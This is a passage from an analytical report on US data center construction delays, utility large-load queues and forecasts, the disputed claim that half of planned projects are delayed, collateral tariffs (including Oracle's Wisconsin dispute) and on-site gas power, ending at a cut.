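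PG&E's pipeline shows how unreliable a single quarter's total can be. In autumn 2025 it was 9.6 GW, according to Energy Central's *PG&E avoids ‘big bets’ as data center demand softens*. Utility Dive reported that it fell to 7.3 GW at the end of the year and 5.1 GW in March 2026, then rose to 12.7 GW by the end of June. PG&E attributed the changes to stricter vetting, and Conde attributed the increase to new projects entering its latest group study. Projects totaling only 490 MW had signed connection agreements. Chief executive Patti Poppe expected PG&E to serve 1.8 GW of new data center load by 2030, about 14% of the pipeline.

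In early 2022, Georgia Power was planning for about 400 MW of growth by the winter of 2030–31. It raised that forecast to about 6,600 MW in October 2023, mostly because of data centers and other large customers, and to about 8,200 MW in January 2025. It also files quarterly reports on its large-load pipeline with the state's Public Service Commission, so regulators can track projects' progress and changes in their size and timing. In December 2025, the commission approved about 10,000 MW of new power supply for the company.

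The forecast rose more than sixteenfold in less than two years. The 2022 figure now looks far too low, because committed customers accounted for more than 15 GW by April 2026. It won't be clear for another four years whether the later forecasts are too high, and by then customers will already be paying for much of the new supply. Georgia's filings are therefore good evidence of how fast a forecast can change, but other states can't yet get a completion rate from them. AEP Ohio's figures have the same limit, because they show how many developers signed contracts, not how many built data centers.

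The success rate that ERCOT proposed in May would come closer, because it follows a fixed group of projects to a fixed date. But it would count some delays as failures, since a project that missed the March deadline might open in June. Projects due within a year are also more likely to open than projects due in 2032, because their developers have usually ordered equipment and started building. Applying their success rate to the whole queue would probably make the forecast too high.

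## Are half of planned data centers delayed, stalled or canceled?

Planners still lack a reliable completion rate, but the press has been repeating all year that it is half. The figure probably began as a February 2026 forecast that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide that year would open late. The best records of outcomes suggest that about a quarter of the data centers due within a year miss their date. Half of everything developers have announced may well never be built, but that is a different claim, and nobody can check it yet.

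### From "delayed" to "canceled"

Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects, based its forecast on 777 data centers larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. The firm expected 30% to 50% of the 16 GW, or roughly 5 to 8 GW, not to open by the end of the year. That total counts a project delayed from December to January the same as one delayed to 2029.

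The range was a judgment based on the year before. Sightline found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was late and that another 10% of projects had pushed back their opening dates. Latitude Media (2026) and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describe the 26% as a share of 110 projects, not of capacity. Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the report, told Latitude Media that developers had planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of labor and equipment, so the 2026 group would probably do worse. Sightline wrote more tentatively in its newsletter, which TMIA reposted, that "it wouldn't be surprising" if 30% to 50% ended up delayed.

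Sightline's construction figures implied more delays than it forecast. The firm said construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a project that hadn't started by late February would normally miss December. On that basis, 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, would be late. For only 50% to be late, developers would have had to start and finish 3 GW in ten months. Either Sightline expected some projects to be built unusually fast, or it undercounted the projects under construction.

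Sightline's announcement, Latitude Media and Axios describe the forecast as global, but TechSpot (2026) applied the same range, 140 projects and 16 GW to data centers planned in the US. Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled* quotes a Tom's Hardware article that gives the US portion as about 12 GW, a Sightline figure that had appeared in Bloomberg. Latitude Media says most of the 5 GW under construction was in the US. American projects were therefore further along than the rest, so a global range probably overstates how many US projects would be late.

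Cancellations were a small part of the original story. Sightline had recorded nine in a database of 777 projects, and Wang told reporters that delays were the norm. But on the day the report came out, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that the late projects "may never be built at all." Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace the popular version of the story to a Bloomberg article of 1 April about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. They say several technology sites published stronger versions of it within days.

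| Date | Claim | Which projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 30% to 50% of capacity will be late | Worldwide, due in 2026 | Sightline Climate |
| April 2026 | A third to a half "likely to be delayed or totally cancelled" | US, due in 2026 | TechRadar |
| August 2026 | Up to 50% "now delayed or canceled" | All planned US projects | Raman |
| October 2026 | 50% "currently being delayed, stalled, or canceled" | Planned buildouts, with no year given | Amir |

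The August version comes from *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled* (Raman, 2026), an article on a small site critical of utilities. Raman credits a Bloomberg analysis, as reported by the Economic Times. This version of the claim no longer specifies a year and covers every planned project in the country. The article's summary also presents a forecast as a statement about the present, although the article itself still describes the projects as "at risk."

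### Where did TechRadar get its 50%?

The source of the figure in Amir's headline can't be confirmed. Sightline's forecast is the most likely source, because TechRadar had already published a version of it in April, citing Bloomberg, but there were other possible sources by October. Goldman Sachs had estimated that only 50% to 60% of capacity would open on time, and an analyst at the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification body, had said in January that about as many large projects had "progressed little, or even stalled" as were moving ahead. Neither Sightline's forecast nor TechRadar's April summary contains the word "stalled", so the headline may combine several sources.

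None of these sources supports the headline as worded. Sightline and Goldman Sachs forecast delays over the next year or two, and the Uptime Institute described only very large projects.

### The SemiAnalysis rebuttal

Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through local filings and satellite images. They published their rebuttal on 18 June 2026 and made two main arguments.

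They say Sightline missed most of what was under construction. They counted more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers' own sites alone. They suspect that Sightline mainly tracks large, publicly announced projects, many from inexperienced developers, and that these are the most likely to be delayed.

SemiAnalysis also argues that most of the supposedly delayed capacity was never going to open in 2026. For example, the developer of Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas, announced that the first 300 MW would open in 2026, but SemiAnalysis found no news since then and no sign of construction in satellite images. Another developer was still looking for a customer when it announced a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase in early 2026. SemiAnalysis forecasts that early projects like these will open in 2028 or later, so it doesn't count them as delayed when they don't open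 in 2026. In the six months to June, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those they rent.

The undercounting argument is strong, and other figures support it. Sightline told Axios that nearly 6 GW had opened worldwide in 2025. Goldman Sachs puts the US total alone at 8.5 GW, according to the American Public Power Association. Some of the gap exists because Sightline deliberately leaves out data centers below 50 MW and those announced before 2024. But with this much capacity missing, its database can't be used to calculate a failure rate for the whole industry.

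The claim that Sightline's sample leans toward megaprojects has less support. Its 140 projects due in 2026 averaged about 114 MW, which is large but ordinary for a new data center, though some may be the first phases of much bigger campuses. SemiAnalysis doesn't show that any of its examples were in Sightline's data. It also blames the 50% claim on "vibe-coded" forecasts, meaning forecasts that people generated with AI tools and barely checked. Sightline uses AI to collect information but says its researchers review the results, and SemiAnalysis offers no evidence that they don't.

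The small revisions don't prove much either. A forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong, and in June nobody could yet compare this one with what would open by December. SemiAnalysis also cites as a success its prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, but by June that prediction had matched only CoreWeave's own guidance.

Much of the dispute is about which date to measure delays against. If a new developer announces 300 MW for 2026 and nothing opens, Sightline counts a delay because the developer missed its own date, while SemiAnalysis counts none because it never believed that date. Both can be right, but Sightline's approach is more useful to a utility, because a request for power also comes with the developer's own date. SemiAnalysis's approach is more useful to an investor who wants to know whether the AI industry is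 running short of computers.

Both firms also have a commercial interest in this dispute. SemiAnalysis markets a rival dataset and mentions it throughout the rebuttal. Sightline's customers pay to learn which projects are real, so a high failure rate helps its sales. It is unclear whether Sightline has answered the criticism, but it was still giving the same estimate in July, under a new name.

### One forecast under two names

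In June 2026, Sightline's co-founders, Zou and Taylor, announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that the company was becoming Currence. That month, *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cited Currence for the claim that perhaps half of the year's projects would be late. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported what looked like a new Currence study, but its figures were the same as Sightline's in February: 777 data centers, 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. At least some of these numbers would have changed in five months if they had been measured again, so the Sightline and Currence figures should be counted as one estimate.

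Zou and Taylor also made a new and much broader claim, that "roughly half of announced US capacity will never get built." It appeared in the announcement of a product that scores more than 1,000 data center projects on eight measures of credibility.

### Which half?

Several other analysts give figures near 50%, but they count different things. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reports the Uptime Institute's view that half of planned data centers won't be built or will take longer than expected. *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) gives the bank's May forecast. Jefferies, another investment bank, found that only half of the US capacity scheduled for 2026 was under construction, according to a research note reported by The Register.

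| Source | What it counts | Period | Observation or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute, in Robb | Half of planned data centers won't be built or will be slow; its analyst was discussing those above 100 MW | No end date | Forecast, based partly on progress so far |
| Sightline Climate | 30% to 50% of capacity worldwide will be late | Due in 2026 | Forecast |
| Goldman Sachs | 50% to 60% of US capacity will open on time | One to two years from May 2026 | Forecast |
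| Jefferies, in The Register | 12 of 24 GW of US capacity is under construction | Due in 2026 | Observation |
| Currence, in Zou and Taylor | About half of announced US capacity will never be built | No end date | Forecast |

The only observation in the table is about construction. It doesn't show how much of the 24 GW will open late, because some buildings under construction will be late too.

Goldman Sachs research cited by the American Public Power Association found that, in the past, about 72% of the data centers scheduled to start within the next four quarters did so on time, so about 28% were late. The data come from Aterio, which uses permits, company announcements and satellite images. Sightline's figure for 2025, from a separate database, is similar at 26%. These figures are the best available evidence on short-term delays, and both are much closer to a quarter than to a half.

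Goldman's forecast is worse than this record partly because it looks further ahead. The bank found that projects scheduled for later dates are less likely to open on time, and developers have scheduled far more capacity for 2027 (36.3 GW) than for 2026 (13.6 GW). Capacity would still grow rapidly if nearly half of it were late. If half of the combined 49.9 GW opened on time, about 25 GW would open in two years, compared with 14.9 GW in 2024 and 2025 together. In November, Goldman said an additional 52 GW could open in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

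Over a longer period, failure rates of half or more are plausible. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) describes an estimate that implies about 65% of announced capacity will not be built. Robb reports that developers in Georgia canceled 6 GW of large-load projects in the three months to September 2025. Sightline's nine recorded cancellations don't rule out these higher figures, because a developer that runs out of money has little reason to announce it, and SemiAnalysis says hyperscalers also drop many sites quietly.

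Announced data centers and utility power requests only partly overlap. A hyperscaler may request power at four sites and announce one, or none. A utility therefore couldn't use even a precise failure rate for announced data centers to work out how much requested power to remove from its queue.

### What is holding projects up?

Many late projects had dates that their developers were never likely to meet. SemiAnalysis says a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so a newcomer that promises in 2025 to open in 2026 has little chance. Wang also found that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. This is one of the better-supported findings because two rival firms agree on it. According to Data Center Richness, companies that have never operated a data center account for 145 of the 277 GW of planned capacity that Aurora Energy Research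 tracks.

A data center project in New Jersey moved quickly even though it missed its schedule. In March 2025, its developer, DataOne, announced plans to deliver the first 50 MW to the cloud company Nebius in four months and 100 MW by the end of the year. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building. By mid-December, about 25 MW was running. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after the announcement, which it calls very fast for the industry.

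Among the outside causes, the evidence is strongest for a lack of grid capacity. Utilities have given applicants connection dates years away. AEP Ohio, for example, offered nothing before about the end of 2031. SemiAnalysis, which generally plays down delays, puts the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. BloombergNEF says grid constraints are holding up projects in the US and Europe. A quarter of the 2026 projects in Sightline's database hadn't disclosed how they would get power. But a long wait for the grid doesn't always put a project behind schedule, because an experienced developer will plan for it from the start.

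Some delays caused by permits and local opposition are thoroughly documented, but it's hard to tell how much capacity they affect. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in New Mexico that would run on its own gas turbines, avoiding the wait for a grid connection. State officials found that one of the campus's two power plants could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the 250-ton threshold for a major source of pollution. After about 7,155 public comments, they delayed their decision and ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these still needed a new gas pipeline, which the state had refused to let cross public land. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029.

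The totals for local opposition are less clear. Denning cites a Data Center Watch count of 75 projects, worth an estimated $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Because the count combines blocked and delayed projects, it doesn't show how many might still be built. SemiAnalysis argues that opponents mostly stop early proposals that had no equipment on order and no connection agreement. Bills to suspend data center construction had appeared in at least 12 states by April, but many of the places involved have few projects. In Maine, where developers had planned less than 5 MW, the governor vetoed a statewide ban. SemiAnalysis's argument holds better for 2026 than for later years, since Wilden reported that most of the capacity Orennia considers at risk after the midterm elections is in states with large queues.

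The April stories focused mostly on the shortage of transformers and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. SemiAnalysis reports that most of the critical items take more than a year to arrive, and several large manufacturers are booked three to four years ahead. One transformer component has a quoted wait of three to five years. But a shortage doesn't necessarily delay a given data center. Large companies pay in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue, and some buy from Chinese suppliers. The known delay from late deliveries in the New Jersey case was two months. Transformer shortages also delay utilities' substations, so equipment may be the cause of some delays that developers blame on the grid.

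The evidence on labor is the thinnest. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists skilled labor among the shortages threatening even projects backed by big technology companies. SemiAnalysis mentions inflated wages and on-site housing for workers in Abilene, Texas. This suggests that workers are scarce and expensive, but doesn't show how many months of delay result.

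SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) uses satellite images and reports that projects under construction are advancing on schedule and that most delays occur before developers clear the land. This supports ranking power and permits above labor as causes of delay, since labor matters most once building starts. But Tom's Hardware earlier used SynMax's data to report that 40% of AI data center construction sites might be more than three months late, and the companies denied it. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless SynMax is now comparing progress with its own predicted dates, or many sites have caught up.

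### Do utilities' requirements cause the delays?

Deposits and long contracts probably explain very little of the delay in 2026. None of these estimates attributes any of the delay to them, and a data center due to open in 2026 would usually have arranged its power years earlier, before most of the strict terms existed. Virginia's new contract rules, for example, don't start until January 2027.

Proving that a project is ready shouldn't take a serious developer long. BloombergNEF describes minimum maturity requirements, such as showing control of the land, as a low burden. Collateral is harder to raise and could delay a developer that has no tenant yet, but this would mostly affect projects due after 2026.

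During the pauses in central Ohio and Texas, developers had to wait whether or not they could meet the terms. The large number of requests was part of the reason for both pauses, so speculative requests can delay real data centers even where screening rules don't.

The requirements cause some cancellations by design. A developer that withdraws rather than post collateral adds to the count of canceled projects, even if its data center had no prospect of being built. Combining withdrawals like those in Ohio with delayed construction projects produces a high failure rate that is of little use for understanding either group.

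SemiAnalysis says speculative requests in Texas began to slow after Senate Bill 6. ERCOT's totals don't show this, because its queue was still growing in the summer of 2026. New requests might have grown even faster without the law, but SemiAnalysis gives no figures to show this.

### What had opened by late 2026?

In early December 2026, there was still no public national count of the data center capacity that had opened during the year. The best substitutes are midyear forecasts and counts of construction, and they differ a great deal.

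SynMax forecast in July that 14 to 16 GW of data center capacity would open in the US in 2026. It put SemiAnalysis's forecast at 21 GW and considered that too high, because about 2 GW was on land that nobody had cleared and several more gigawatts would have to open unusually early. SynMax had found just under 35 GW of projects that had cleared land since April 2025, which it believes covers nearly everything due from 2025 to 2027. If projects are missing from its images, its forecast will be too low. SynMax also sells its data, so it has a reason to show that a competitor is wrong.

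Applying Goldman's historical rate of 72% to the 13.6 GW scheduled for the year gives a lower figure, about 9.8 GW. This is only a rough check because the rate is a share of data centers, not of gigawatts. Still, 9.8 GW would be a record, above the 8.5 GW that opened in 2025. SynMax's forecast would be an increase of 65% to 88% over 2025. Even Sightline's Wang told Axios in February that 2026 was on track to beat the previous year.

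Construction figures also point to growth, but firms disagree on what counts as under construction. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* cites a figure from the real estate firm CBRE of 5.99 GW under construction in the US in 2025. The broker JLL found more than 66 GW in North America by mid-2026, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge*. Construction can't have grown elevenfold in a few months, so the two firms must be counting different things. JLL places 77% of its total in "frontier" markets, which a survey of established markets would miss.

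*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reported in October that 60 GW was under construction. It identified more than 24 GW at 40 campuses that was due in 2027. Most of that capacity was over halfway done, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside the buildings. Equipment on site is much better evidence that a project is real than an announcement is, but it doesn't show that the data centers have power.

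Two other figures are easy to mistake for measures of completed construction. JLL's 25 GW of "absorption" in the first half of 2026 includes space that tenants leased before it was built. Construction Dive (2026) reports that the number of operating US data centers tracked by the firm Cleanview rose by 124% between 16 March and 24 August. The country is unlikely to have more than doubled its data centers in five months, so much of the increase probably came from Cleanview finding sites that were already open.

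A final count for 2026 won't settle the argument over the 50% figure unless people first agree on how much capacity was due to open that year. If 15 GW opens in the US, the middle of SynMax's range, that would exceed the 12 GW in Sightline's US figure and the 13.6 GW in Goldman's schedule, but fall 38% short of the 24 GW that Jefferies counted. To measure delays properly, someone would have to take a project list compiled before the year began and check which projects opened.

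## Do the requirements also turn away real projects?

A project list would show which data centers opened late, but not which good projects developers abandoned because they couldn't meet a utility's terms. Developers rarely explain why they leave a queue. One of the clearest public disputes concerns a project that stayed, a $15 billion campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Oracle told a court in June 2026 that the state's collateral rule would push investment elsewhere, and dropped the case two months later.

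### Oracle's fight over collateral in Wisconsin

The developer Vantage is building the campus with Oracle and OpenAI, and the first phase needs 1.3 GW. We Energies, the local utility, has to add power plants to serve it. In April, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin approved a special tariff for such customers but made the utility's proposal much stricter (*PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff*, 2026). The commission changed the minimum contract to 15 years and lowered the size at which the tariff applies from 500 MW to 100 MW, according to Insight on Business' *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK’d*.

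The dispute was about credit. A customer must post collateral for the full value of the power plants We Energies builds for it unless it has a rating of at least A- from S&P or A3 from Moody's and passes tests of its cash and tangible assets. Oracle's rating was BBB, two steps below A-. WisPolitics reported that Oracle estimated its collateral at about $7 billion and the bank fees at more than $100 million a year. If the $7 billion covers the first 1.3 GW, it comes to about $5.4 million per megawatt, compared with $1.5 million at Dominion.

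Julia Robin, an Oracle vice president, said in an affidavit that only a handful of companies worldwide could meet the requirements (Kaeding, 2026, *Oracle Sues Wisconsin Regulators Over Data Center Financing Rules*). The Citizens Utility Board, which represents Wisconsin customers, replied that Ohio and Indiana also use an A- rating. Both have a point, because the rating test is ordinary but a company that fails it has to post far more collateral in Wisconsin than in those states.

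We Energies sided with Oracle. On 10 June, the developers Vantage and Cloverleaf and the utility's parent company asked the commission to reopen the case, arguing that the rules would "significantly narrow the pool of investors" in Wisconsin data centers. They wanted the commission to let companies with any investment-grade rating post only part of the collateral and guarantee the rest. Oracle offered to post 10%, or $700 million. Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026) quotes the utility's argument that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before other customers lost anything.

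Tom Content, who runs the Citizens Utility Board, answered that borrowing is hardest when a company is already short of cash, so the security has to be in place before trouble starts. The board's expert noted that Enron still had an investment-grade rating four days before it filed for bankruptcy protection. On 9 July, S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, which supported the board's case better than the Enron comparison did. The commission let the request lapse that week.

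Later that month, Scott Lauber, chief executive of We Energies' parent company, told investors he had "confidence" that Oracle would post the collateral (WisBusiness, *WEC Energy Group CEO confident Oracle will meet collateral requirements*, 2026). He had reasons to sound worried in front of regulators and calm in front of investors, so neither statement is strong evidence. Oracle moved to drop its lawsuit on 17 August, leaving the rules in force (Kiefer, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*, 2026), which is better evidence than either statement.

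A fee of $100 million a year is about 0.7% of the cost of the campus, so Oracle could probably afford it. Work on the site had also begun, which made it a bad time to leave. The case suggests that even very strict collateral requirements won't stop a project this far along, but it is much weaker evidence of how they affect a company that is still comparing sites.

### Do large deposits favor hyperscalers?

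Collateral costs a developer without a credit rating far more than it costs a company with excellent credit. A Dominion customer with excellent credit might post $45 million for a 100 MW data center, which costs $900,000 a year if its bank charges 2%. A developer without a credit rating has to post the full $150 million, and its bank may require the same amount in cash to back it. If the developer could have earned 10% on that cash elsewhere, the collateral costs up to $15 million a year, nearly 17 times as much.

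Part of that difference is a fair price for risk, but it also affects sound projects whose developers are new or small. pv magazine's *Utilities can manage data center demand with focused tariffs and rate design* (2025) cites an estimate that AEP Ohio's tariff may add nearly $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW data center. At Port Washington's cost of roughly $11.5 million per megawatt, a data center that size would cost about $1.15 billion to build, so the tariff would add less than 1%. A developer that already has a construction loan can absorb this, but $10 million may be more than a developer has if it is still paying for land options and engineers with its own money.

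Sierra Club's *Put a Ringfence On It* (2025) defends the Ohio tariff's requirements, arguing that they make even well-financed customers get serious about what they need, while "real estate dealers working out of their apartment in Florida" would struggle to finance the collateral without a very solid business plan. That is probably true of the dealers, but the collateral requirement also excludes a competent developer with a good plan whose tenant hasn't signed yet, and the article doesn't offer a way to distinguish the two.

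These rules favor companies with little debt relative to their income, not necessarily the biggest ones. Most hyperscalers fit that description, but not all. In the Wisconsin case, Microsoft and Vantage, an independent developer, met the credit requirements, but Oracle did not, despite having a market value of $592 billion in June.

Small projects are often below the size at which large-load tariffs apply. Utility Dive reported that the average threshold has risen since early 2025, although Wisconsin went the other way. The developers most at risk of being turned away are therefore small companies with large projects. Some will find a hyperscaler to guarantee the contract, as AEP Ohio's rules allow a financial sponsor to do. They can then still build, but the hyperscaler will know that the project depends on its guarantee and can bargain for a lower rent.

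### Is it fair to single out data centers?

Utilities can generally treat groups of customers differently if they have a good reason. The technology companies and Ohio's manufacturers say AEP Ohio had no good reason to write a tariff for data centers alone. The manufacturers' appeal is still before the state's supreme court.

Most utilities avoid the argument by defining the customer by size. A threshold in megawatts is the most common test, according to RMI, an energy research nonprofit. This may change little in practice. Legal Planet's *A Tariff on Data Centers Could Help Them Pay Their Fair Share* (2026) describes PG&E's proposed tariff as one for "large-load customers (read: data centers)." A neutral threshold is easier to defend legally, because the utility can point to a 200 MW customer's effect on the grid, whatever the customer makes. But a steel mill or battery factory then has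 to accept terms that the utility designed for an industry with many more speculative projects.

Wisconsin's rule suggests that requirements could also depend on how much the utility has to build for a customer. Robin complained that the commission had asked Meta for no collateral for its 220 MW data center in Beaver Dam. But a different utility, Alliant, serves Meta's site, and the site isn't expected to directly require new power plants, so other customers would have none to pay off if Meta left. The comparison supports the commission more than it supports Oracle, at least for the part of the collateral that covers power plants.

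This approach also partly answers the complaint that data centers pay for other industries' risks. A factory that needed its own power plant would post far more collateral than a data center beside a strong line with spare power. The approach is harder to administer than a simple threshold, because the utility has to show which plants and lines it is building for each customer.

### Would developers go to another state?

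Writing for the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Colorado, Montalbano calls data centers "mobile capital" that will go wherever energy is cheapest and fastest to connect. Like the Buckeye Institute, she argues that strict tariffs will push them to move to other states or rely on their own power plants. Her main evidence is the drop in AEP Ohio's pipeline of projects, but that drop doesn't show whether the projects were real or, if they were, where they went.

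The rest of the evidence suggests that developers move mainly to get power sooner. In everything PE's *Bloom Report Signals Shift to On-Site Power for AI Data Centers*, Natalie Sunderland of Bloom Energy said the company's survey of 152 decision-makers showed them moving to regions "where capacity can be secured faster." Bloom sells on-site fuel cells, so it benefits if customers believe waiting for the grid is hopeless. But *The sprint* (2026), from Rabobank, a Dutch bank with less at stake, also links the rapid growth in Texas to faster permitting, and neither company attributes the moves to deposits.

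Developers also have fewer lenient states to choose from. CoBank's *Rate design* finds that US filings increasingly follow a recognizable model of long contracts, minimum bills, collateral and exit rules. In August, a survey for New Mexico's regulator concluded that the new large-load tariffs were the strongest legal tool for protecting utilities and customers from the cost of failed projects (New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026)). Findings like this make other states more likely to adopt similar terms, though the survey's conclusion doesn't address how many good projects the tariffs deter.

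The amounts still differ, and E3 warns that the varied designs make costs hard to compare between utilities. A single clause can determine how much a particular company must post. Texas's draft rule of March 2026 would have accepted a guarantee from a parent company rated at least BBB- or Baa3, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas issues proposed rules for large load interconnections*. Oracle's S&P rating would have just met that standard even after its downgrade, while Wisconsin wanted billions of dollars in collateral.

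A developer that moves for easier terms also risks those terms changing before it arrives. On 24 July, the Texas commission proposed substantial payments for large loads. Texas Observer's *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* reported that it was still undecided whether large loads would have to pay directly for the wider grid as well as their own connections. Ten days later, the governor stopped all new connections.

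No source so far names a data center that left one state for another because of a deposit. Some probably have, since companies compare total costs, and these moves could go unreported because companies keep their plans private.

### Who signs first, the tenant, the lender or the utility?

For an independent developer, the timing of a deposit can matter more than its size. A tenant wants to know that the site will have power before it signs a lease. A lender wants the lease, because the rent will repay the loan. The utility wants collateral, which the developer can't provide without the lender. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) finds the same three elements in the industry's latest deals: power, customer commitments and financing.

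A hyperscaler building for itself doesn't have this problem, because it is its own tenant and can pay with its own cash. A developer has to persuade the tenant, the lender and the utility to commit at nearly the same time, which it can do with conditional contracts. The tenant signs a lease that takes effect only if the utility commits to a date, and the lender approves a loan but releases the money only when both the lease and the electric service agreement are signed. To arrange these contracts, the developer first needs a credible date and price from the utility, and then enough time to negotiate.

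Staged payments can provide both. At AEP Ohio, $100,000 buys the developer of a 500 MW project a study with a date it can show to tenants. The developer then has 60 days to sign and another 30 to post collateral, which comes to about $277 million at the illustrative price used earlier. The first payment is easy, but the second is about 2,800 times as large, and there are no payments in between. Three months is a short time to complete a lease and a loan of that size, so a developer that starts looking for a tenant only after the study will probably fail.

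Texas's draft rule would have required a large payment earlier in the process. According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer would first have signed an intermediate agreement, showing site control, progress on permits and readiness to develop, and the utility would then have had 60 days to start the study with ERCOT. The developer of a 500 MW project would have posted $25 million in security when it signed the agreement. The National Law Review objected that this came before anyone had fully studied whether the connection was feasible. The objection is strong because a developer without study results has little to show a tenant or a lender. The draft would have credited what remained of the security toward the later $25 million fee, so the developer wouldn't have had to raise the whole sum twice.

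The same article also notes that many state and local incentives go only to companies that haven't yet committed to a location, so early proof of site control could be used to argue that a developer would have come without the incentive. An option to buy land should reduce this risk, since the developer can still walk away. But a developer might have to choose between convincing the utility that it's committed to a site and staying eligible for tax breaks.

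A middle stage might work better than either version. After the study, the developer could pay a moderate deposit to hold its capacity for about six months while it signed a tenant, then post full collateral when the lease took effect. One House version of Texas's Senate Bill 6 included part of this idea. Once a utility had approved a request and received a qualifying payment, it had to preserve the customer's contracted capacity unless it later refunded the payment (Texas Legislature). Such a commitment gives the tenant some assurance that the capacity will be available.

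Reserved capacity sits unused while the developer negotiates, and another project may be ready for it. Utilities limit this by setting milestones and releasing the capacity if the developer hasn't obtained a permit or a lease by a set date. But milestones can also penalize a developer for delays it didn't cause. Boldt warned that the Texas draft could impose significant penalties for a late load ramp, and a developer may be late because its tenant's chips arrive late. Milestones are most useful early on, when they test what the developer can control.

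### Building a gas plant instead

Some developers try to avoid the queue by generating their own power. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026, data centers worldwide had about 2 GW of on-site gas plants operating and about 114 GW more planned, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* gives two narrower counts from the research firms Cleanview and Occam Edge.

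| What it counts | Projects | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas plants planned at data centers worldwide | 115 | 114 GW | Bloomberg |
| The part of these under construction | Not reported | 7.5 GW | Bloomberg |
| Data centers that plan to generate power on site | 59 | About 90 GW | Axios |
| Data centers that would rely mainly on their own power | 12 | 10.6 GW | Axios |

Only about 7% of the planned gas capacity was under construction. The data centers that would rely mainly on their own power also account for far less than the 90 GW that developers plan to generate on site. This suggests that most developers want a plant to supplement the grid or to supply power until they get a connection. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI started its first Colossus data center within months using mobile gas turbines, and the site now has a grid connection. A developer that follows this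 route still has to meet the utility's requirements later.

These plans deserve at least as much doubt as the requests in a utility's queue, because a developer can announce a gas plant without posting collateral. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that much of the forecast off-grid capacity won't materialize and called it "a flimsy way to deploy AI." Turbine makers do ask for money, however, and in Bloomberg's *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power* (2026), BloombergNEF analysts point to rising turbine costs and supply bottlenecks.

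Reliability is another concern, because an isolated site has to buy its own backup capacity, while the grid can cover the loss of one plant with hundreds of others. A small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel generators, which residents blamed for noise and burning lungs. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

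The spares add up quickly. Suppose a data center needs 100 MW from turbines of 20 MW each, and each turbine works 95% of the time, independently of the others. With five turbines, the site has full power only 77% of the time. A sixth raises this to 97% and a seventh to 99.6%, which still leaves about 33 hours a year with too little power. With seven, the owner has bought 40% more turbines than it normally uses, and a fault in the gas supply could still stop them all.

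Probably little of this comes from utilities' requirements. Based on the Buckeye Institute's cost figures, a 100 MW data center with an average load of 90 MW would pay between $9 million and $58 million more a year for on-site gas power than for power from a large plant on the grid, though it would save on transmission charges. AEP Ohio's tariff may add nearly $10 million in the first year, which is at the low end of that range. A developer could rarely justify building its own plant just to avoid the tariff, but it might be able to justify one that let the data center open five years sooner.

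The location of the projects supports this. Texas has more planned on-site gas capacity than any other state, and its commission hadn't yet adopted its deposit rules when Bloomberg published its figures. Cheap gas and a long queue for grid connections explain the Texas projects better than the deposit rules do. Pomerantz, who wants data centers to stay on the grid, also blames slow utilities and grid operators. He writes that data center customers "care about speed above all else," and would offer them faster connections in return for terms that benefit other customers.

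Collateral may still be the deciding factor for a developer with weak credit and a long wait for a grid connection. Such a developer would also have trouble financing a gas plant, so it is more likely to drop the project than to power it off the grid.

### Accepting interruptions to connect sooner

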